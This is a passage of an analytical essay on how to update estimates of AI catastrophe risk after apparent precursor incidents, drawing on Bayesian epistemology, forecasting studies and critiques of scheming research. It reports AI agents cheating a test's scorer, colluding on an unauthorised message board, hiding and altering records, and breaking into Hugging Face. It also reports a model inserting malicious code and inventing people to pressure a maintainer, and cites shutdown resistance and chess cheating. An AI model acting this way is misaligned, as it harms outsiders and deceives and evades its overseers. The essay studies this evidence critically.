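So far the argument has assumed that people imagined the precursor and gave it a probability. In *Recollection Bias and Its Underpinnings*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2017) draw a lesson from 9/11 that is the opposite of Alexander's. They argue that hardly anyone had considered that hijackers might use airliners as bombs, so Americans should have raised their estimates of the risk enormously. They compare this to drawing balls from an urn with very weak beliefs about its contents, equivalent to having seen 0.01 red balls and 10 white ones. The chance that the next ball is red starts at about 0.1%. Drawing one red ball raises it to 1.01/11.01, or about 9%, roughly 90 times as high.

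One estimate puts the chance of an attack as large as 9/11 somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2013 at 11 to 35%. That fits Alexander's view that such an attack would happen sooner or later. But the estimate covers the whole world and includes years after the attack, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that a new method of attack undermines any model that assumes attacks will follow the old pattern.

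Viscusi and Zeckhauser also give a reason to distrust people who say they saw an event coming. In their survey of more than 900 American adults, over 60% said that the risk of another attack by aeroplane was no higher than they remembered believing it was before 9/11. Better airport security could justify that answer, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that it improved enough. They think people either updated too little or remember their old estimates as higher than they were. Someone who says they already expected an AI incident may be misremembering too, and the best check is a forecast written down beforehand. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* lists such forecasts for the next year or so, along with how its author should update if they turn out wrong.

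People who never imagined an event have to work out afterwards how likely they would have said it was. *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks* (Zeckhauser, Kousky and Pratt, 2009) conjectures that they then overshoot, going to 5%, say, when the evidence supports only 1%, and that people update too little on familiar risks. After the 1993 floods around St. Louis, house prices fell by about 3% on land with a 1-in-500 yearly chance of flooding, but hardly changed where the chance was 1 in 100. Compulsory flood insurance may explain part of the difference. But two centuries of records are far too short to measure a once-a-century risk precisely, so homeowners there still had a lot to learn, although they already knew about floods. Likewise, people have discussed AI break-outs for years but seldom observed them, so they still have a lot to learn about that risk.

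Reconstructing a prior after the event can also exaggerate a risk. *Inferences from alarming events* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1982) studies risks that nobody notices until something bad enough happens. Suppose a large accident comes after 20 quiet years. A smaller accident would also have caught people's attention, so the 20 years tell us about all noticeable accidents, and large ones must happen less often than about once every 20 years. Ignoring this can easily overstate the risk by a factor of three.

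Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to assign a probability to a possibility someone had never considered. One proposal, Reverse Bayesianism, is that a new possibility should take probability from the old ones without changing the ratios between them. Suppose someone thought that AI would either be harmless (75%) or help criminals (25%), and now gives a 20% chance to AI systems causing harm on their own. The old probabilities would become 60% and 20%. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that this can't be a general rule, because a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. For instance, an AI with aims of its own might refuse to help criminals. Schipper (2025) proposes a rule that lets people drop their prior altogether if they weren't fully confident in it. The 1/x rule therefore can't show that someone overreacted to an incident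 of a kind they had never thought about.

### People who hear the story after the event

Bayes' theorem is also hard to apply when a person knew the evidence before thinking of the theory. By 1915 astronomers had known for at least 50 years that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory doesn't predict. Einstein found that his new theory implied the shift, and rightly became more confident in it. But he was already certain of the shift, so P(E) was 1, and Bayes' theorem would leave the probability of his theory unchanged. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

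According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the usual reply is that Einstein learned that his theory implied the old data. One difficulty is that standard Bayesian theory assumes people already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Another is that a physics student might hear that Einstein's theory explains Mercury's orbit before hearing anything else about it, and so have no earlier opinion of the theory to revise.

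Somebody who first reads Carlsmith's six premises after the Hugging Face break-in is much like that student. Other people may have counted such an incident years ago, but this reader hasn't, so their first estimate should include its likelihood ratio. They should also check whether the scenario was written before the event, because a scenario gets less credit for fitting an event its author already knew about. Carlsmith published his premises five years before the break-in.

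### Whether to trust a more frightened self

Carlsmith's advice to be as worried now as you expect to be later makes sense only if your later judgement will be good. Philosophers call a strict version of this advice the Reflection principle. It applies the expected-evidence rule to the probabilities a person expects to have in future, however they arrive at them. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that many objections to the principle resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew that he would lose his reason when he heard the Sirens.

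Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you will take it tomorrow, you have no reason to believe today that you can fly. Briggs's solution is to subtract the expected error. If r is the probability you will give later, then:

probability now, given that you will later say r = r − the amount by which you expect r to be too high

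With no expected error, this reduces to the Reflection principle. Briggs applies the principle to a scientist at a small university who believes they have made a groundbreaking discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs within three months, for good reasons. If this scientist expects to learn true and relevant facts and to reason well about them, the scientist should doubt the discovery now.

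Carlsmith accepts that fear can mislead. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once they board, and shouldn't raise it in advance. But on AI he mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen the systems and will know much more about them. He adds that if he meets powerful AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, that should count as evidence too. Computers beating people at chess, for example, turned out to be weaker evidence about AI in general than many had expected.

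In his example, the later self puts the probability at 50% after meeting the scary smart model. If that judgement is sound, today's probability should be 42%. If it is likely to be 20 points too high, today's figure should be 26%, and if it is likely to be 30 points too high, 18%. Today's estimate can therefore vary by 24 percentage points depending on how far one trusts one's own later alarm, which is three times the 8 points that meeting the model would add to the 42%.

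## Doubts that the observation is a step of the scenario

People who agree on every fact about an incident can still disagree about how to interpret it. When an AI system breaks into a company's servers, one person may conclude that an AI has escaped human control, while another sees software that its developer built for hacking and then failed to monitor. The second person can accept the previous sections' account of how to update on a step and still deny that this incident was one.

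Doubt about whether an incident was a step in the scenario can matter more than disagreement about the remaining steps. Suppose a scenario has a 2% probability and requires a step that has a 20% probability. If the step has certainly happened, the scenario's probability rises to 10%. If an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the incident was the step, and that otherwise it has no bearing on whether the step happens, the step's probability rises to 44% (30%, plus 20% of the other 70%) and the scenario's to 4.4%. For a sceptic who puts the chance at only 5%, the scenario's probability rises to 2.4%.

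Lying is a typical case. Many takeover scenarios require AI systems to deceive the people in charge of them. Prospect quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, as saying that developers are catching their AIs in lies and are fairly sure the AIs knew better. But a language model can also produce a falsehood by mistake, or because a prompt led it to.

### Four tests of a match

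It helps to ask whether anyone specified the event in advance, whether it matches the scenario in cause as well as appearance, whether people who expected it went looking for it, and whether it would have happened even if the scenario were false.

Specifying the steps in advance matters because a long story contains so many details that almost any incident can be matched to one of them in hindsight. Vague predictions, such as "an AI will do something its developers didn't want", deserve little credit even if they were made before the incident.

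The cause matters because it usually connects the event to the later steps. A town should worry about its other levee walls if one collapses under high water, but it has much less reason to worry if a lorry knocks one down, even though the hole is just as big.

A deliberate search makes a single sighting less informative. Suppose test runs are independent, and an AI model misbehaves in 1% of them under a reassuring theory and in 5% under an alarming one. If testers try once and see the misbehaviour, the likelihood ratio is 5. If they try 300 times and report only that it happened at least once, the ratio is about 1.05, because at least one case was 95% likely even under the reassuring theory. But the full count would be very informative, since 15 cases in 300 would favour the alarming theory by more than 200,000 to 1, and 3 cases would favour the reassuring theory by more than 1,600 to 1.

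So worried people can produce good evidence if they report how many times they looked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this when it checked whether Claude models would continue an attempt at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview continued the attempt 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability that the event would have happened even if the scenario were false, and the other three tests mostly help to estimate it. Treating a low value as the probability that the scenario is false is a mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

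### Ape language and AI scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, raised doubts of this kind about research on "scheming", where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want. The paper compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Nobody had worked out how often such a pair would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every session, and the videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated demands for an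 orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues think much scheming research relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated language. For example, GPT-4 became famous for pretending to be blind to get a hired worker to solve an online puzzle. People seldom mention that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain away. But the study also defined unexpected moves as cheating, and a model may make those simply because it plays badly.

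They also propose a useful control for some experiments that tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then to shut down, where researchers report that the model sometimes resists shutdown. The control would give a model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavered just as much, the original result would show how models handle contradictory orders, and would be poor evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

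These criticisms are a good reason not to count a staged blackmail scene as a step towards catastrophe, but they are not evidence that AI is safe, and Summerfield and colleagues don't present them as such. A badly controlled experiment has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so someone who raised their probability because of it should return to their earlier probability, and no lower. Summerfield and colleagues also concede that the comparison with apes is limited, because AI capabilities are growing fast.

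### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 break-in. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the opening of their report, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all running separately, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test of hacking skill, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. They had found a way to get the answers within four hours, but wrongly feared that the scorer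 would fail them for cheating. They tried to disguise the cheating and alter records of it, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

The event was fairly well specified in advance. Carlsmith had listed breaking out of contained environments and using resources without permission among his warning shots. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wrote that people had predicted the broad outline long ago, but admitted to not having accurately predicted details such as the agents' reasoning. OpenAI was also measuring how well its models could hack, so worried researchers hadn't coaxed a model into escaping.

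It is harder to judge whether the agents' motive matches the scenario. In Carlsmith's scenario, AI systems seek power only as a means to some other goal, and some agents joined the attack to get login credentials or shared infrastructure. This weakens the objection that METR found agents that wanted a test score, while takeover stories are about AI systems that want power. The match still lacks a goal that reaches beyond the test, because an agent that cares only about its score on one exercise may have little use for permanent control over humanity.

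The test itself may also have caused much of the trouble. Another commenter noted that, by the report's estimate, 30 to 40% of the programs the agents had to attack couldn't be broken in the intended way, and that impossible tasks are well known to make AI agents cheat. This makes the break-in more likely in a fairly safe world, where developers can fix their tests. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because people also unknowingly set impossible tasks in ordinary work.

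An experiment could show how much the impossible tasks mattered, but METR couldn't run one on the model responsible for about 95% of the activity because OpenAI had shut it down. The investigation also covered little outside the week of 7 to 13 July, and its terms excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for more, saying investigators should find out what motives drove such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

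### Mythos 5 in the British test

AISI's security team discovered the second incident on 28 July 2026, when it noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems during a test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by several models at one challenge. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 attempts by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

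AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the attacks did not involve an escape. The programmer Simon Willison found them "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents caused by different failures, and that the incidents shared a lack of monitoring.

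But the conditions explain only part of what happened. AISI writes that it did not anticipate how extensive or severe the behaviour would be, and nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. In some attempts, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means, but the agent also behaved this way in attempts where it had all the instructions it needed.

A more charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 thought its targets were part of the exercise, since it called them "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They took the model's working notes from just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model carry on in a simulation that couldn't affect anyone. With about four additions, the model began to answer, more often than not,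 that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but only when asked separately. Even with sixteen additions, it attacked in every run.

An honest mistake about who was real therefore can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often treated ambiguous clues as proof that the maintainer was simulated, and all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported that conclusion, which allowed the model to continue the task. Anthropic reviewed separate incidents of its own and likewise found that Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

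When the notes also included an explicit order not to attack, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Three is too many, but a system determined to attack regardless of orders would have attacked in the other 22 as well. The evidence about the model's reasoning is weaker than the evidence about its actions, because it comes from the model's own written reasoning and answers, which Summerfield and colleagues had warned may not reflect what produces a model's behaviour.

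To see how common the problem was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer, including two that never did. Such large differences suggest that capability doesn't inevitably produce the behaviour. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that their alignment was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra's figure is doubtful because the model usually wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

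The two incidents match different parts of the usual stories:

| Feared step | Hugging Face break-in | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| An AI leaves its confinement | Yes | No, AISI had allowed internet access |
| It attacks outsiders without permission | Yes | Yes |
| It deceives people to get its way | Rarely | Yes, with invented identities |
| Agents cooperate without permission | Yes, about 1,200 of them | Slightly, some reused what an earlier agent had left behind |
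| It pursues a long-term aim of its own | Not shown, the main aim was to trick the scorer | Not shown, the aim was to finish the task |
| It does damage on the scale of Carlsmith's premise 4 | No | No |

Someone who counts both incidents as "an AI escaped and deceived people" has combined the break-out from one with the deception from the other.

### AI as a normal technology

Some sceptics doubt both the scenario's numbers and the claim that the observation matches one of its steps. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay mainly in control of advanced AI, and they expect that control to make up more and more of human work. They think "superintelligence" is incoherent as people usually conceive it. On this view no takeover is coming, so an agent breaking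 into a server is an accident that calls for better controls rather than a step in the scenario.

An earlier essay in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter is titled "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object that these probabilities lack meaningful foundations. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of millions of drivers, but there are no such records of civilisations that built advanced AI.

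This objection is much stronger against the starting probability than against the update. A person can think that an incident is three times as likely if AI systems are hard to control than if they aren't, without knowing how likely they are to be hard to control. Estimates of this ratio are uncertain too, but experiments can improve them, as the AISI replays did. A government deciding whether to restrict AI can't avoid the question, because either choice implies some view of whether the risk is large enough to matter.

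### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026) proposes reporting more than one number. Suppose a die has one side with a star, two blank sides and three hidden sides. Belief is the share of the evidence in favour of a star, 1/6. Plausibility is the share left after removing the evidence against a star, the two blank sides, so it is 4/6. A person asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

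For a catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% between evidence for it (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

In one forecasting study, a worried group put the risk at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The worried group might have 0.15% evidence against catastrophe and 99.8% ignorance, while the sceptics might have 49.95% evidence against it and 50% ignorance. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think the groups meant this, since their arguments suggest that their beliefs differ too.

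The format suits the question of whether an incident was a step of the scenario. An analyst might find 30% support for a match and 20% against, and leave the other 50% unassigned. The belief in a match is then 30% and its plausibility is 80%. These two figures are more informative than the single probability of 60%.

But the proposal is better for describing a disagreement than for calculating an update, because turning these figures back into a probability can give strange results. Suppose both groups learn of an incident that provides 1% support for catastrophe and none against. Under either of the main rules that Lohn describes for combining evidence, the sceptics' probability rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, while the worried group's rises from 25% to 88%. The worried group had so little evidence before the incident that even a tiny amount more outweighs it. Lohn accepts that the combination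 rules can produce paradoxes and that experts may be no more accurate with belief and plausibility than with probability.

### What sceptics said would count

People who take these incidents seriously reply that demanding a perfect match lets a sceptic dismiss any precursor, because there will always be some difference to point to, such as an impossible task or a safeguard that somebody had switched off. Early incidents will nearly always be smaller than the step in the scenario, and many will happen in trials, where developers first try out their strongest models. If a genuine precursor had a 70% chance of passing each of the four tests, independently, it would pass all four only 24% of the time, so someone who required all four would dismiss about three-quarters of genuine precursors.

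It is better to let each test raise or lower the likelihood ratio. The expected-evidence rule also applies. If no incident short of catastrophe would raise a sceptic's probability for the scenario, a year without incidents should not lower it.

Summerfield and colleagues rejected the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the stakes are so high. They said that judging evidence by how much the outcome matters invites groupthink. They are right that the stakes shouldn't affect the probability estimate, but high stakes can still justify acting on a low probability, as when people insure their houses against fire.

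A year before the two incidents, the sceptics had also written that better evidence would show harmful behaviour that nobody had instructed, with measured frequencies, control conditions and comparisons across models and situations. AISI's incident and the follow-up experiments meet most of that standard. The behaviour doesn't fully meet the definition of scheming, because Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal its testers had set, though by means they hadn't authorised. By the sceptics' own criteria, the evidence justifies a real increase in the probability that AI agents will deceive and attack people to finish a task, and a much smaller increase in the probability that they have hidden aims of their own.

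Narayanan and Kapoor also offered predictions that could test their view. *AI is not normal technology* argues that those about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Such failures would mainly be evidence about how capable AI is becoming, the subject of Carlsmith's first premise, and would hardly settle whether either incident was a step towards losing control. To help settle that, sceptics could state now which features, missing from these incidents, would make the same conduct count as such a step. These might include ordinary use, safeguards that were switched on, and a task that the agent could have completed honestly.

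## What forecasters say AI precursors would change, and what has changed

In 2023 a group of AI sceptics said in advance what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI. For eight weeks the two groups looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

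The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they stayed so far apart. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave a reason that had little to do with the sceptics' arguments, which was that GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to take the risk more seriously.

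The study defined catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. An AI that took permanent control but left a billion people alive and working wouldn't count, although it would satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise. This strict definition explains only a little of the gap, though, because the medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 32% and 1%.

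### Measuring what a question is worth

A question is useful to a forecaster if the answer would change their mind and they don't already know what it will be. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these two requirements in a measure called value of information. Write S for the catastrophe and E for the event the question asks about. The distance between an old probability p and a new one q is:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

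The value of the question is the average distance the person expects to move:

value of information = P(E) × D(P(S | E), P(S)) + P(not E) × D(P(S | not E), P(S))

This is the standard formula for expected information, and it reproduces the worked example in *Roots of Disagreement*. Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She also gives a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her probability of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, learning whether an AI does this by 2030 is worth 0.0045 to her. That is about 2% of the 0.217 she would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

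That value is small, but it was about as high as those of the best questions for the worried camp as a whole. Each participant's own best question tended to be worth more. For the median worried participant, it was worth 5% as much as knowing the outcome in advance, and for the median sceptic, nearly 10%.

A companion measure, value of discrimination, is positive if two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and negative if they should expect to disagree more.

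### What each camp would conclude

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The table gives some of the median answers. "Yes" is the probability of catastrophe if the event happens by 2030, and "no" is the probability if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Yes | No | Sceptics: chance of event | Yes | No |
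|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction by AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
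| An AI swings or heavily influences an election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year or more on average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people and needn't average out exactly.

Economic growth, a common subject in arguments about AI, would change neither group's median forecast. A theoretical solution to making AI safe would lower the worried group's median to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. For each group, the most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

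The evaluators' finding in the first row would raise the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe tenfold. The largest possible increase was a hundredfold, because they thought the finding 1% likely. Their answers imply that only about a tenth of the futures that end in catastrophe would include such a finding by 2030, which fits with most of them expecting dangerous AI to take much longer. The median sceptic thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median worried forecaster.

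The worried camp disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. One participant would have added ten percentage points because the finding would mean powerful AI was coming sooner. Others would have been slightly reassured because it would show that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem in time.

The same ambiguity affects deadlier warnings. One question concerned two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The worried participants' median probability of catastrophe after such events was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% in a version they spent about an hour on, which is lower than if the events never happened. The sceptics' median rose instead, from 0.3% to 1.3%. Differences in wording may explain some of this, but people evidently find it hard to predict even whether a disaster would raise or lower their estimate.

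### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The question about what evaluators would find was the best one for bringing the two camps of forecasters together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that answering it would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair from opposite camps.

| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe now | With the finding | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
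| Blake, a sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, worried | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | – | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If the evaluators do find these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before, because Yael will move up by nearly eight points and Blake will hardly move. They get closer only if 2030 arrives without the finding and Yael becomes less worried. To calculate the expected gap, Rosenberg and colleagues gave the finding a compromise probability of 22.2%:

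22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is one point less than the current gap. The published figure is 21.5 points, a reduction of 5.35%, and the measure is calculated on a logarithmic scale.

The expected-evidence rule explains why the reduction is so small. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, so if we use Yael's 31.5% probability for the finding, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. The gap shrinks only because the compromise gives some weight to Blake's lower probability. Even with Blake's 15%, it would shrink only to 20.9 points.

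The institute accepts that when people disagree this much, probably no single question could bring them much closer, because if they knew of one they would already disagree less. The participants didn't say how they would react to several surprises together, which might matter more than any one of them. The two camps also agreed about some early steps. Their median probabilities that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 were 90% and 88%, so the arrival of such AI wouldn't by itself resolve much of their disagreement.

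### Whether events have met the terms

The question about evaluators resolves "yes" only if METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group concludes by the end of 2030 that the best models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild".

The incidents of July 2026 do not meet this standard. The Hugging Face break-in is somewhat relevant to acquiring resources, but neither there nor in the British test did an evaluator find that AI has all three abilities. The question stays open for another four years.

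The incidents may still make a finding more likely. Suppose they persuaded both Blake and Yael that the chance of one is now 60%. Yael's probability of catastrophe would rise from 22.9% to 26.1% and Blake's from 0.20% to 0.21%, widening the gap between them to almost 26 points. Incidents would probably widen the disagreement in this way before they could settle it.

The question about researchers changing their minds is also open, but a "yes" looks less likely than it did. One of the five, Paul Christiano, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He gives no probability, but he doesn't sound like someone who has halved his estimate. If he hasn't, a "yes" would require three of the other four to halve theirs. This was the question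 most likely to widen the gap between the camps' forecasts, because a "no" would raise the worried median to 32% and leave the sceptics' at 0.1%.

### What experts expect if AI progresses quickly

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth round, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts gave one estimate assuming AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. The middle column shows their estimate without either assumption, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

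| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

An expert with these median numbers who later sees rapid progress should only double their estimate of the risk by 2100, from 5% to 10%. The institute describes rapid progress as multiplying the risk by about five, which is correct as a comparison between the rapid and slow scenarios, but nobody in 2026 is starting from the slow one. The rest of the fivefold difference comes from how far the expert would lower their estimate after seeing slow progress.

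That doubling was the experts' response to an imagined world four years ahead, not to anything they had seen. They answered before the July incidents, and many things besides AI's abilities would have changed in the world they imagined. Some argued that faster progress is dangerous mainly because it leaves society less time to adapt, which is a belief about society's response as much as about AI. Carlsmith's "scary smart" example is another reason for caution, since people who actually meet such AI may react more strongly than they predicted.

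The panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also meet this definition, so the smaller disaster is a necessary step and the 1/P(E) rule applies exactly. Learning only that such a disaster happens at some point before 2050 would raise the experts' probability of a catastrophe by then from 2% to 3.2%, and the superforecasters' median from 0.88% to 1.3%.

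An early disaster could justify a bigger change. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that the disaster, if it comes, will come by 2031, which makes the overall probability of a disaster by then about 15.5%. Seeing one by then could raise their 2% probability of a catastrophe by 2050 to as much as 13%, but it would reach 13% only if a disaster that early preceded every such catastrophe.

In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. On the panel in mid-2026, the medians were 2.4% for superforecasters and 5% for experts. AI had advanced enormously in between. The comparison is rough, though, because the institute recruited different experts for the panel, so their lower median doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

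### Forecasts made after the July incidents

Measuring the effect of the July incidents would require asking the same people the same questions again. The institute planned to devote the panel's next round to the benefits of AI, so that round would not provide the comparison.

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* gives median forecasts from four leading AI models on 10 September 2026, using a definition of catastrophe similar to the human experts': 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two are more than double the human experts' forecasts from May and June. The incidents may not explain the difference, because the forecasters were also different, and the dashboard was new, so it had no published forecast from before July to compare. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

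Another set of forecasts is more useful for judging precursors because it assumed surprisingly fast AI progress. Each model assumed that, six months ahead, an index of AI capabilities would reach a score that the model had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. This assumption raised the models' forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, or from 0.47% to about 0.67%, an increase of about 0.2 percentage points.

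### One writer's eleven claims

The blogger Liam Robins put his p(doom) at 3.38% in 2025 and raised it to 17.42% on 6 August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) explains the change claim by claim, so readers can separate the revisions prompted by events from those he made for other reasons.

Robins used a list of eleven claims by the podcaster Liron Shapira, each of which is a reason why AI might not destroy us. He gave probabilities to most of them and combined these into what he calls his inside view, which rose from 37.5% to 42.2%. Only three of the probabilities changed:

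| Claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people at all significant mental tasks isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People would spot a misaligned AI and stop it from taking over | 20% | 30% |

The third change came from the warning incidents and made Robins more hopeful. He had feared that AI would go from harmless to deadly in one jump. Instead there had been a series of alarming but survivable incidents, and companies and officials were reacting to them. Robins writes that the past year has "disproven" the idea of a sudden jump. That is too strong, because the early incidents show only that some dangerous behaviour appears gradually. The worst kind could still appear suddenly later, especially if more capable systems learn to hide it. He admits that it is too early to tell whether companies and officials are doing enough.

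The same sort of incident also made him more pessimistic. He doubted that intelligence brings goodness partly because AI systems had hacked into other people's databases and sent each other secret messages while admitting that this was wrong. He called this evidence fairly weak, and a change in his views on moral philosophy also contributed.

A simple calculation reproduces his totals to within 0.2 percentage points, so it can show how much each change mattered. In 2026, about 33 points of the total came from a misaligned AI that people fail to stop, and about 9 from things going badly even with an aligned AI. Applied in turn to his 2025 numbers, the faster arrival of powerful AI raises the inside view to 41.8%, less faith in the moral goodness of intelligence raises it to 46.7%, and more faith in people's ability to stop a dangerous AI lowers it to 42.0%. So even if the incidents caused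 all of the change about moral goodness, their overall effect was close to zero. If they caused less of it, they lowered his estimate.

Nearly all of the rise from 3.38% to 17.42% came from a change of method. In 2025 Robins had multiplied his inside view by three factors:

- 0.75, because past predictions of doom had been wrong
- 0.2, because superforecasters weren't worried
- 0.6, because AI developers and governments didn't seem worried either

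Together the three factors cut the inside-view probability to less than a tenth of its original value. He called them Bayes factors, but he applied them to the probability instead of the odds. Applying them to the odds would have given 5.1% instead of 3.38%.

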